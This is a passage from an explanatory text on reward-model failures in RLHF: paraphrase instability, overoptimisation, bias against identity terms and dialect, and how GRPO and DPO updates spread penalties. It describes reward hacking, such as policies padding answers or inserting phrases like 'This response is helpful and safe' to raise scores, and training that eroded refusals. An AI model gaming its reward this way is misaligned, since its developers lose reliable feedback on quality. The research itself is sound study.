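These rates come from a deliberate attack, and ordinary differences in wording would cause far fewer reversals. Some edits also changed more than wording. One turned a gentle reply to someone who drinks to relax into the more flippant "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". A warning that a response may be misleading is also information a reader might reasonably use. Still, a reward model that gives credit for a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe" could train a policy to add it to every answer.

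The researchers then tried to detect the edits from the reward model's internal numbers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts these numbers into a much longer list, mostly zeros, whose entries are often easier to interpret. In the first Skywork model, a classifier trained on the original numbers distinguished paraphrased pairs from unedited ones with only 50.9% accuracy, compared with 94.6% using the longer list. Accuracy with the longer list fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, so the classifier had probably learned some features of GPT-4o's writing as well as signs of instability.

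A correction fitted to the same list restored 81.3% of the preferences reversed by added phrases, but only 20.5% of those reversed by paraphrasing. An added phrase strongly affects a few entries, while a paraphrase makes small changes throughout the text, which are harder to undo.

### Responses found by training against the score

The paraphrase search kept altering text until the score changed. Training a policy against a reward model is a similar search, but the responses do not have to keep the meaning of a good answer.

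Reward models can misjudge the value of length. Lambert and Calandra list a bias towards long responses among the known problems of models trained with RLHF. Suppose human tutors always use 50 words to explain each useful fact. A student gains 1 point from each fact but loses 0.2 points of attention for every 50 words. If f is the number of facts and L is the length in blocks of 50 words, the true value is f − 0.2L. In the tutors' explanations L always equals f, so each explanation is worth 0.8f, and a reward model cannot learn the separate effects of facts and length from these records. If it divides the credit equally, as in the earlier example of short questions and praise, it scores a response as 0.4f + 0.4L.

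| Explanation | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 facts in 150 words | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 facts in 300 words | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 facts in 600 words | 6.0 | 0.6 |

This reward model makes no errors on the human tutors' explanations, including any the developer held out for testing. It fails only when a policy starts to pad its answers, and the failure grows as the score rises, resulting in overoptimisation.

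Researchers study overoptimisation by plotting two scores as a policy moves away from its starting point: a proxy score from the reward model used for selection or training, and a gold score from whatever the experiment treats as the truth. The horizontal axis is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's choice of responses has moved from the original. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran a well-known experiment of this kind in 2022, using synthetic data. According to Yang and colleagues, Gao's team found that a larger reward model and more training data can reduce overoptimisation.

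The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The usual formula for the divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

It is 0 for a single response, about 1.8 for the best of 16 and about 5 for the best of 405.

Selecting the highest-scoring of n responses favours those whose scores are too high. But random errors alone would not make the gold score fall. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the selected response's gain in quality is on average half its gain in score, and both gains keep growing with n. The gold score falls only if errors are largest where quality is low, as with padding.

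Yang and colleagues tested whether their text loss changes these curves. They trained proxy reward models on 20,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With some of the reward models trained with the usual loss, the gold score levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 150 responses, while the proxy score kept rising. With the text loss, the gold score rose throughout. For reward models with seven billion parameters, the gold score finished about 1.5 above its starting point with the text loss, compared with 0.5 with the usual loss.

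The weaknesses appeared sooner in reinforcement learning with PPO. The gold scores of policies trained on the usual reward models began to fall early in training. With the text loss, the reward model's score and the policy's gold score rose together. When Yang and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels at random, most of the usual reward models did even worse, while those with the text loss held up much better. Averaging the scores of several reward models, or taking the lowest, also helped, but less than the text loss did.

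Some standard reward models with seven billion parameters still showed overoptimisation, so using a larger model was not enough to prevent it in these experiments. Yang and colleagues did not have the computing power to test models above ten billion parameters. PPO also made only one pass through the prompts, so the results do not establish that a text loss prevents overoptimisation under longer training.

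The gold score also has a serious limitation, because it comes from another reward model. That model was trained on the full data set from which Yang and colleagues took their prompts, and it labelled the training data for the proxy models. If the gold model overvalues long answers, a proxy that learns the same bias will appear accurate, and padding will raise both scores. The experiment can detect disagreement between a proxy and the gold model, but not mistakes they both make about what people want.

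A developer can also update the reward model as the policy changes. Wu and Choudhury did this with DIAL on a set of prompts that a chatbot should either answer or refuse. After each round of PPO, they treated the policy's latest responses as unlabelled data from a new topic and adapted the reward model to them. The policy learned faster and did better on held-out prompts than one trained with a fixed reward model. Another language model judged whether each response complied or refused, which is a clearer criterion than general quality. But the task had only a few hundred prompts, and it would be harder to adapt the reward model to a policy with a much wider range of responses.

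### What the labels in these tests measure

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark depends on which mistakes the benchmark's pairs can reveal. RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, has separate groups for ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Yang and colleagues' smaller reward model, trained with the usual loss on 400,000 pairs, was right on 95.5% of the ordinary chat pairs but only 38.0% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The version with seven billion parameters reached only 52.4% on the hard pairs. An average over all four groups would hide most of the gap between ordinary and hard chat.

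A reward model can also score well on a newer benchmark and still rank other pairs of responses poorly. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, the Skywork model based on Llama scored 87.0% on RewardBench 2, which covers factuality, mathematics, safety and other skills. It correctly ranked only 61.9% of the harmlessness pairs before any edit, and 28.4% of the pairs in another set, each of which contained a true answer and a false one. The last figure may partly reflect labelling errors, because answers were labelled automatically by their similarity to reference answers, and a true answer in unusual words could be labelled false.

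Some of the tests in this section had more objective answers, such as whether a mathematical solution was right or which item was the odd one out in a list of food. The others relied on people's preferences, human marks or another model's judgements. None of the tests compared a reward model's scores with a delayed outcome, such as what a student remembered months later. The reward model trained on citations, described earlier, was tested against a delayed outcome in its held-out pairs, but only for papers that people had written.

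Lambert and Calandra argue that developers commonly assume a rising reward means a better model, although nobody has proved that the reward score correlates with later evaluations. In the tutoring case, a developer could test this by giving students lines from the newly trained tutor and waiting for their exam results. The lines should include some with low scores, because otherwise the developer would never find out which good lines had scored low.

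## Low scores for words, groups and dialects that appeared beside harm

The earlier calculation with H and T predicts that a harmless word will lose value if it appears in the training data mainly alongside harm. Scoring each word on its own is one way to look for such words in a real reward model, because the model's accuracy on pairs of responses doesn't show which words raise or lower its scores.

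In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models based on Google's Gemma have about 256,000 tokens, and those based on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. The tokens include word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

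One developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", with 4.56 for "LOVE". Its lowest scores, from about −9.2 to −9.6, went mostly to words for murder and sexual violence, Hitler's name, and slurs. A plural noun for Black people and the word "pathologist" were also in this range, both at −9.25, just above "killers" at −9.31.

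The Llama-based model gave "freedom" a high score. Most of its lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of code, but "homosexuals" scored −11.31, the second-lowest of any token and slightly below "jihadists".

We should expect these words to score below "love", because none of them is a sensible answer to the question. But most of the vocabulary makes no more sense as an answer, and the identity terms scored far below a typical token. Across the tokens that all ten models share, the average score was −5.3 in the Gemma-based model and −6.8 in the Llama-based one.

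Christian and colleagues also reversed the question and asked for the worst thing ever. Negative words tended to score higher, as they should. But when the researchers searched the Gemma-based model for very low-scoring answers of two or three tokens, they found "Jews" in the results for both questions. A low score is appropriate on the second question, because naming a group as the worst thing ever would be hateful. Low scores on both questions suggest that the model penalises the word whatever the question, as a linear score with a negative weight on the word would. But this evidence is weak, because each of these answers also contained a fragment of code, and code scored badly on both questions.

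### Comparison with human ratings

EloEverything is a website where people see two things, people or concepts from Wikipedia and choose which to rank higher. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million of these choices, made by 12,515 users about more than 7,000 items. They then had the reward models score the same items as answers to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

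| Item | Rank from human choices | Average rank from reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | about 202 | 6,591 |

The gap for "Black people" is the largest in the table, and it is hard to dismiss as a reasonable low score for an odd answer, because people judging the same item placed it near the top. But "Electronics" also fell by almost 3,900 places, and that word is unlikely to appear mainly beside harm, so a large gap can have other causes. The website's users may be unrepresentative, and they also saw pictures and answered a slightly different question.

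Overall, the human and model rankings agreed modestly. Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.29 between humans and reward models, meaning they ordered about 64% of pairs of items the same way. Between two reward models, it averaged 0.55, or about 78% of pairs.

Agreement was even weaker at the bottom of the ranking, where τ was 0.08 among the 100 items that people ranked lowest, compared with 0.19 among the 100 they ranked highest. People put the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. With agreement this weak, it probably means little whether a group's name ranks just above or just below a violent word, and it matters more that the name is near the bottom at all.

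### Whether rejected examples explain the low scores

Christian and colleagues suggest that identity terms are overrepresented in unsafe or rejected training examples. This could happen if testers often tried to provoke a chatbot into insulting minorities, and raters then rejected the insults.

Suppose that in 100 training pairs only one of the two responses names a particular group, and raters reject that response in 90 of them because it is insulting. If the reward model has no other feature to use, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the weight on the group's name is the logarithm of wins over losses:

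ln(10/90) = −2.2

The model would then predict that a harmless response naming the group has only a 10% chance of beating an otherwise equal response that doesn't. If the developer adds 400 harmless pairs and the response naming the group wins half of them, the totals become 210 wins and 290 losses, the weight rises to −0.32, and the chance rises to 42%. A model that could also detect insults would put most of the remaining penalty on them.

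Hate speech classifiers have had a similar problem. Christian and colleagues cite three papers on it, including Dixon and colleagues' *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018). The classifiers flagged too much text containing words such as "Muslim" and "mosque", which were common in hateful training examples and scarce in neutral or positive ones. If this imbalance is the cause, adding harmless text that contains the words should reduce the error, as the extra pairs do in the calculation.

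The explanation remains a hypothesis for reward models. Christian and colleagues studied finished models, often with poorly documented training data, and did not train any on altered data. They also found two other influences on the scores.

Word frequency could explain some low scores for unusual terms, because common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even though a reward model is supposed to measure quality. For the "greatest thing" question, the relationship was significant in eight of the ten models, and in five after allowing for how positive or negative each word was. But frequency doesn't account well for the low scores of familiar words such as "Jews". The Gemma-based model also gave one of its highest scores to "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own.

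The other influence is the language model the reward model was built from. The two models from the same developer had the same preference data, but one gave its lowest scores to violent words and slurs and the other gave them mostly to code, so the preference data alone cannot explain the difference.

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma. Across 27 positively worded questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The original Llama and Gemma models, before any preference training, differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

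Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In separate runs with more data, the final gap was smaller, and overcoming most of it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs. Even that many pairs didn't close the gap between either model and one based on Qwen, a third family of language models.

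Yang and colleagues trained two reward models on more than 630,000 pairs, using the text loss described earlier, and the models still showed a large gap. Christian and colleagues suggest that this loss may preserve the language model's biases as well as its knowledge, although they did not test this separately. The Gemma-based and Llama-based models with the low-scoring identity terms were trained with the same method.

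The follow-up makes pretraining a serious alternative explanation for the low scores of identity terms, because a language model is trained on a great deal of hostile text about minorities before it is trained on any preference data. But the follow-up did not measure identity terms, so it doesn't establish that explanation. To separate the two explanations, a developer could train the same language model twice, once on the usual preference data and once on data in which identity terms are equally common in chosen and rejected responses. If the low scores came mainly from rejected examples, they should largely disappear in the second model.

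### From one word to a full response

Developers almost never use a reward model to score one-word answers. In a linear score, features that both responses share cancel out, so a penalty on "Jewish" won't affect the comparison when the prompt leads both responses to use the word. A penalty on a group's name can still affect the choice between a response that mentions the group and one that doesn't, such as wedding advice that includes same-sex couples and advice that leaves them out.

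A neural reward model can also score a word differently in a sentence than on its own. To study longer answers, Christian and colleagues ran a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient on the small Gemma-based model. The method starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps some of them to raise or lower the score.

Putting bold markers around "LOVE" raised its score from 4.56 to 9.05, although the markers add nothing to the answer. Longer high-scoring strings mixed words of praise with emoji and broken grammar, while the longest low-scoring ones consisted almost entirely of code fragments. The identity terms appeared only in the results for very short answers. These searches show that meaningless features affect the scores of longer text too, but they provide little evidence about how the model would score an ordinary paragraph that mentions a minority group. A direct test would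 use pairs of natural responses that differ only in the group they name.

### African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind for dialect in *Rejected Dialects*. They compared African American Language (AAL) with what they call White Mainstream English, often known as standard American English. AAL is a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and pronunciation.

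Researchers took 1,843 non-programming examples from RewardBench and translated each prompt and its two responses into African American Language. They used ten rules for grammar and ten for spelling that reflects pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" They then scored the original and translated versions with 17 reward models.

All 17 models were less accurate on the translations, by four percentage points on average and by up to seven. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In the iPhone example, one model correctly preferred a refusal in the original version, but after translation it preferred a reply that revealed the PIN.

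The models also gave lower scores to the translated responses, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the model. Even when the prompt was in AAL, every model scored a reply in mainstream English higher than the same reply in AAL. A policy trained on these scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English, whether or not they wanted it to. Some speakers may want that, and Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy.

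The results for text written by people were much less consistent. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs of AAL texts, mostly from Twitter, and their human translations into mainstream English. Six of the models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAL versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. The texts had no prompts, so the models scored them without the context they normally have.

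The translation rules may account for part of the difference. AAL speakers judged the grammar rules accurate. In the work that introduced the spelling rules, students who spoke AAL rated the translations 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. In one translated reply, "upload" became "uploat", which a reward model might penalise as a spelling mistake regardless of dialect. Scoring the same responses with an equal number of random misspellings would show how much of the penalty is specific to AAL.

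Mire and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls partly because AAL is scarce in preference data, a scarcity they checked with a dialect classifier. Scarcity could explain why the models rank AAL responses less accurately, but not, by itself, why they score AAL lower. In a linear score whose weights start at zero, a feature that never appears in training keeps a weight of zero, so it can't lower the score. The penalty would have to come from features that AAL shares with rejected text, such as unusual spelling, or from the language model's pretraining.

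Some of the low scores for African American Language (AAL) may come from its association with harm. Mire and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who found that people labelling toxic language were more likely to mark tweets in AAL as offensive. If raters of chatbot responses make the same mistake, a reward model trained on their ratings will learn to score AAL lower even when the text is harmless.

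### Expressions of uncertainty

A reward model can also penalise a phrase that would help the user. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares the scores of plain statements, statements that express certainty ("I'm sure") and statements that express uncertainty ("I think"). The plain statements averaged 4.03, the certain ones 0.82 and the uncertain ones −1.86.

Adding an expression of certainty lowered the average score by 3.2 points, so part of the penalty on uncertainty may apply to any added phrase. But the uncertain statements scored another 2.7 points lower than the certain ones. Human raters were similarly biased against expressions of uncertainty, though they did not favour expressions of certainty.

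The penalty could arise in at least two ways. Raters may dislike hesitant answers. Or people and chatbots may say "I think" more often when they are wrong, so when raters reject the wrong answers, the reward model learns to score the phrase lower too. In the second case, "I think" is incidental to why raters rejected the answers, but it would still lower the score of a correct answer that warrants some doubt. The averages don't show how much each contributes.

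Either way, the harm is likely to appear late. Suppose a chatbot is only 60% sure that two medicines are safe to take together. A confident answer may please the user immediately, while "I'm not certain, so ask a pharmacist" could prevent an injury next week, too late to affect an immediate rating. *Relying on the Unreliable* also reports that language models trained with RLHF use more expressions of certainty than uncertainty, while models without that training do the opposite. This is consistent with the scores, although RLHF may change several things at once.

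### Measuring which features a score rewards

Researchers can find out what training on preferences changes by comparing a reward model before and after it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used two versions of a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The first was trained on web-based answers, summaries and synthetic instructions. The second was also trained on an Anthropic data set of 160,800 pairs of dialogues, in which raters chose the more helpful or harmless response.

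Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and sexually explicit content. They then fitted a linear score, like the one used earlier, to the reward model's scores, with a separate constant for each prompt. They call each fitted weight a feature imprint.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second. Before training on the Anthropic data, a harmless text scored lower than a harmful one with otherwise identical labels, and afterwards it scored about two points higher. Eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The second model also penalised sexually explicit content, breaches of privacy and text in which the chatbot presents itself as human. Because the second model was trained on additional preference data, this comparison is better evidence that such data can change a feature's value than the one-word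 scores are.

A feature imprint, like the weight on short questions discussed earlier, can include the effect of something nobody labelled, such as rudeness in explicit texts. Revel and colleagues also found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

They tested tone more directly by having another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model had agreed with 74% of the human choices, and it agreed with 71% on the rewritten pairs. The odds of it switching from agreement to disagreement rose by 12% to 13% both when the chosen response had become less positive in tone and when the rejected one had become more positive. The reward model therefore gave a cheerful tone some value of its own, but fairly little.

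Some of the reward model's mismatches with the human choices may not have been errors. Where both versions of the reward model differed from the raters, GPT-4 Turbo's choices matched the raters' only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both versions matched the raters. The raters may have made mistakes on the pairs where both versions differed from them, or the three models may share a bias.

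### Negative weights inside a reward model

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduce SARM, a reward model whose weights a developer can inspect. They trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network used earlier to detect edited text, on the internal numbers of a Llama 3 model. SARM's score is a weighted sum of the features the autoencoder finds, with weights learned from preferences. To describe a feature, they collected passages that activated it and asked GPT-4o what the passages had in common.

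| GPT-4o's description | Weight | One of the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Unethical, illegal or harmful advice | −0.00088 | Services that steal credit card details |
| Derogatory, offensive or illegal text | −0.00083 | A bar joke in which a bartender calls the customers sausages |
| Ethics, privacy and communication | +0.00071 | An invitation to ask further questions |
| Technical or analytical text | +0.00080 | A worked calculation |

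The first feature responded to text that most people would want a reward model to penalise. The second also responded to advice to live frugally and use aliases "when necessary", which could help a criminal or someone hiding from a violent partner. The third raises the score for a polite closing line that has little to do with ethics. A feature can therefore lower the score of harmless text or raise the score of empty pleasantries. A few selected passages can't show how often this happens, and a passage may look milder than the full response it came from.

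Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one feature that was more active in safe responses than in unsafe ones. The scores of the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly moved. This confirms that the feature is active mainly in those preferred responses, but it may detect the standard wording of refusals, which is also common in them, rather than safety. A developer could investigate this by checking whether the feature is active in safe answers that help the user, and in refusals of harmless requests.

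## How a low score turns into avoidance, and why avoidance lasts

A low score has no effect on users until training makes the policy less likely to write the response. Most reinforcement learning for language models does this with the policy-gradient update. When the policy writes response y to prompt x and receives reward r, each adjustable number θ in the policy changes by

Δθ = η r × (slope of log π(y | x) with respect to θ)

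where π(y | x) is the probability of the response and η is the step size. A negative reward makes the response less likely. Probabilities must sum to 1, so other responses gain what it loses, but they do not all gain equally.

### A penalty on one response out of three

Suppose a policy can write only three responses. A contains instructions for poisoning someone and the word "poison". B is advice on keeping a dog away from rat poison, so it contains the word without the instructions. C is a soup recipe with neither. Writing the instructions feature first and the word feature second, their features are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The policy has one weight for each feature, and a response's probability is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights for the features it contains. Both weights start at zero, so each response has a probability of 1/3.

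For this policy, the slope of log π(A) is A's features minus the average features of the policy's responses, which is (1, 1) − (1/3, 2/3) = (2/3, 1/3). If the policy writes A, receives a reward of −1 and takes a step of size 2, the weights become −4/3 and −2/3. The sums for the three responses are then −2, −2/3 and 0.

| Response | Before | After, with shared weights | After, with a separate weight for each response |
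|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| B (harmless, shares a feature with A) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| C (harmless, shares nothing with A) | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

B becomes less likely even though the policy did not generate it and it received no low score. If the responses shared no parameters, B's probability would have risen as much as C's. A second penalty of the same size on A would lower B's probability to 0.13.

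The fall in B depends on the step size. With very small steps, B first rises to 0.34 because it receives part of what A loses, and it drops below 1/3 only once A has fallen to about 0.15. But B falls relative to C from the start.

Comparing responses within a group doesn't prevent this. Suppose the policy writes all three responses, and training subtracts their average reward, −1/3, from each one's reward. B then has an advantage of +1/3, meaning it did better than average. But A's advantage is −2/3, and the three updates add up to exactly the same change in the weights as before.

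The reward in this example is accurate, so the avoidance of B comes entirely from the policy's shared weights. If the reward model has learned to penalise the word "poison", as in the earlier calculation, it also penalises B directly whenever the policy writes B.

### When training against one response lowers similar ones

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this kind of spread in language models trained with DPO, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, even if both become less likely. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the chosen response's probability.

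They first used prompts about whether a model agrees with a statement, training on one prompt at a time with one-word answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
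| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability moved to another spelling of the same answer. In the other rows, the two words had similar meanings and some of the probability moved to words with the opposite meaning.

For example, suppose a language model's row of weights for each word has two numbers, one for disagreement and one for emphasis, with (3, 0) for "No", (4, 1) for "Never" and (−3, 0) for "Yes". Training moves the model's hidden representation in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, −1). Each word's score then changes in proportion to its overlap with that direction, which is −3 for "No", −5 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". The score for "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both.

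The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had each of two chat models write two responses to every unsafe prompt in a set, then trained each model to prefer refusals. The models already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the preferred one. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates fell by similar amounts on prompts not used in training.

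Here the models came to avoid refusing, the opposite of over-refusal, but shared parameters can spread a penalty in either direction. Penalties on refusals don't fully explain the change, because refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal.

Their main correction is to remove pairs whose responses are too similar. They measure similarity by adding up the hidden representations across each response and comparing the totals. On a general preference data set, more similar pairs produced larger falls in the chosen response's probability, while the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other barely predicted the size of the fall. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the chosen response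 also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. Filtering has to discard most of the data, because the benefit disappeared when they kept much more than 15% of the pairs.

### Whole-response penalties in GRPO

GRPO, as described earlier, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage,

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for all the attempts at that question. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this holds at every position when the only reward comes at the end. Suppose six of eight attempts are right. Each token in a right answer gets +0.58 and each token in a wrong one gets −1.73, including tokens in correct steps.

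A correct step that appears in all eight attempts gets no net push, because the six successes add 0.58 each and the two failures subtract 1.73 each. If it appears in both failures but only three of the successes, its total is −1.73 and training discourages it. Successful attempts therefore offset many mistaken penalties. *TTPO* (2026) describes a method that applies GRPO only to failed attempts, which removes this protection. The method compensates by penalising only half the tokens in each failure, mainly low-probability tokens at points where the model strongly favoured others.

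In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how the penalties affect correct answers. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight attempts, made a single GRPO update from the original model, and checked how the probability of the correct attempts had changed. That probability barely rose for some questions and fell for others. When they removed the penalties and kept the rewards, the gains were often several times larger.

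Wrong attempts at the affected questions tended to be nearly right. One question was how many odd primes are below 30. A wrong attempt listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct list of primes as heavily as the mistake.

In a wrong attempt, Deng and colleagues' correction, NTHR, reduces the penalty on the tokens most similar to those in correct attempts. Similarity is calculated from hidden representations and prediction errors. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks.

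| Model | GRPO | No penalties | NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.7 | not tested | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | not tested | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 39.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | not tested | 36.3 |

Removing the penalties altogether lowered accuracy. The gains from NTHR are small. For the largest model, the whole improvement comes from one 40-question benchmark, where accuracy rose from 35% to 47.5%, or five more correct answers.

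Failed attempts often contain correct steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong answers produced during training and found at least one correct step before the first mistake in 88%. On average, the steps before the first mistake made up 34% of the answer. For 8 of 30 competition questions, a model failed 32 times in a row but solved the problem when it continued from the correct opening of one of its failures. The continuations also gave it many more attempts, so some successes may be luck. Liu and colleagues use a process reward model only to find the first mistake, then reward the steps before it and penalise what follows. They report better accuracy than with ordinary GRPO, although the method depends on the process reward model locating the first mistake correctly.

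#### Search queries and tool calls

A similar problem arises when models use tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. They counted a first query as correct if it found the same documents as a query in a successful attempt. By training step 140, about 60% of failed attempts began with a correct query. Yet the probability of the first query fell faster than the probability of the next action, and the models eventually produced nonsense.

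Their correction adds a penalty when an update makes an action less likely, and applies it only to the tokens responsible. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised scores by 45% for a three-billion-parameter model and 37% for a seven-billion-parameter one. Because ordinary GRPO tended to collapse in this task, much of the gain may come from preventing collapse.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a version of GRPO in which each attempt counts once for every turn it contains. It shows that tool calls receive a negative total exactly when failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. Suppose six successful attempts each make one call and then answer, while two failed attempts each make three calls and then answer. Each group makes six calls in total. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward over the 20 turns is 0.6. The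 calls then receive 6 × 0.4 − 6 × 0.6 = −1.2 before rescaling, even though three-quarters of the attempts succeeded. Failed attempts often contain extra calls because models tend to try again after an error, and training then penalises the retries as well as the original mistake.

In these experiments, however, the models called tools about as often as before, but fewer calls ran successfully. Penalising a whole attempt can therefore make a model worse at a useful action without making the model avoid it. The proposed correction raises the advantages of tool-call tokens until their average is no longer negative, compares the rewards of attempts with and without tools, and keeps retraining the model on calls from earlier successes. It improved average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.6 to 4.6 percentage points.

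### Why a mistaken low estimate survives

Once the policy in the three-response example stops writing A, all its responses score 0. None scores above average, so the updates stop and B keeps its reduced share. If B is more useful than C, training can reveal this only when the policy writes B. A response with a probability of one in a thousand appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts.

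Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. They argue that people and organisations can appear risk-averse simply because they repeat actions that succeeded.

Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a learner drops it for good once its total payoff is negative. The probability that the learner has dropped it is 0.50 by trial 1, 0.63 by trial 3, 0.69 by trial 5 and 0.92 by trial 99. The learner is certain to drop it eventually, although its true value is zero. If the option instead pays +1 60% of the time and −1 otherwise, it is worth 0.2 per trial on average, but the learner still has a 0.67 probability of eventually dropping it.

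After a run of bad luck with an option, a learner stops choosing it and so never sees the results that would correct its low estimate. A run of good luck has no such lasting effect, because the learner keeps choosing the option and sees its usual results. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the argument to learners that choose an option less often without giving it up. These learners are closer to a language model, which rarely gives a response a probability of exactly zero.

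If the policy does write B again, a fixed reward model gives B the same score as before. Writing B again can correct the policy if that score is accurate, but if it is too low, each new attempt brings another penalty. Only a new outcome or a new human judgement can then correct the reward model.

### Animals that keep avoiding a danger that has gone

Avoidance can also outlast its cause in animals. In experiments that Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published in 1953, dogs learned to jump over a barrier when a signal came on, to avoid a strong shock. After the experimenters stopped giving shocks, many of the dogs kept jumping for a great many trials. A dog that jumps at every signal never finds out that staying put is now safe.

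The Rescorla-Wagner rule may explain why so many uneventful trials taught the dogs so little. Suppose the signal has a weight of −1 because shocks followed it, and jumping has a weight of +1 because it prevented them. When the dog jumps, the weights add up to zero and no shock comes, so there is no prediction error and the signal keeps its weight. An error can occur only if the dog meets the signal without jumping. The experimenters tried this by blocking the way with a glass barrier, which helped some dogs stop jumping. The shocks were unusually strong, and avoidance learned from milder ones often fades sooner.

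### Agents that predict danger

Neural networks can have the opposite problem, because they forget dangers they no longer encounter. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Once an agent has learned to avoid a disaster, its recent experience contains no examples of that disaster. The network's estimates drift, and the agent eventually repeats the mistake.

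Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, to predict the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a fixed number of moves, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the agent labels the states within that radius as dangerous and the earlier states in the episode as safe. It keeps the dangerous examples permanently and trains the fear model on equal numbers of each kind. It then trains its value estimates towards

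r + (best value available from s′) − λF(s′)

where s′ is the next state, F(s′) is its predicted danger and λ sets the size of the penalty.

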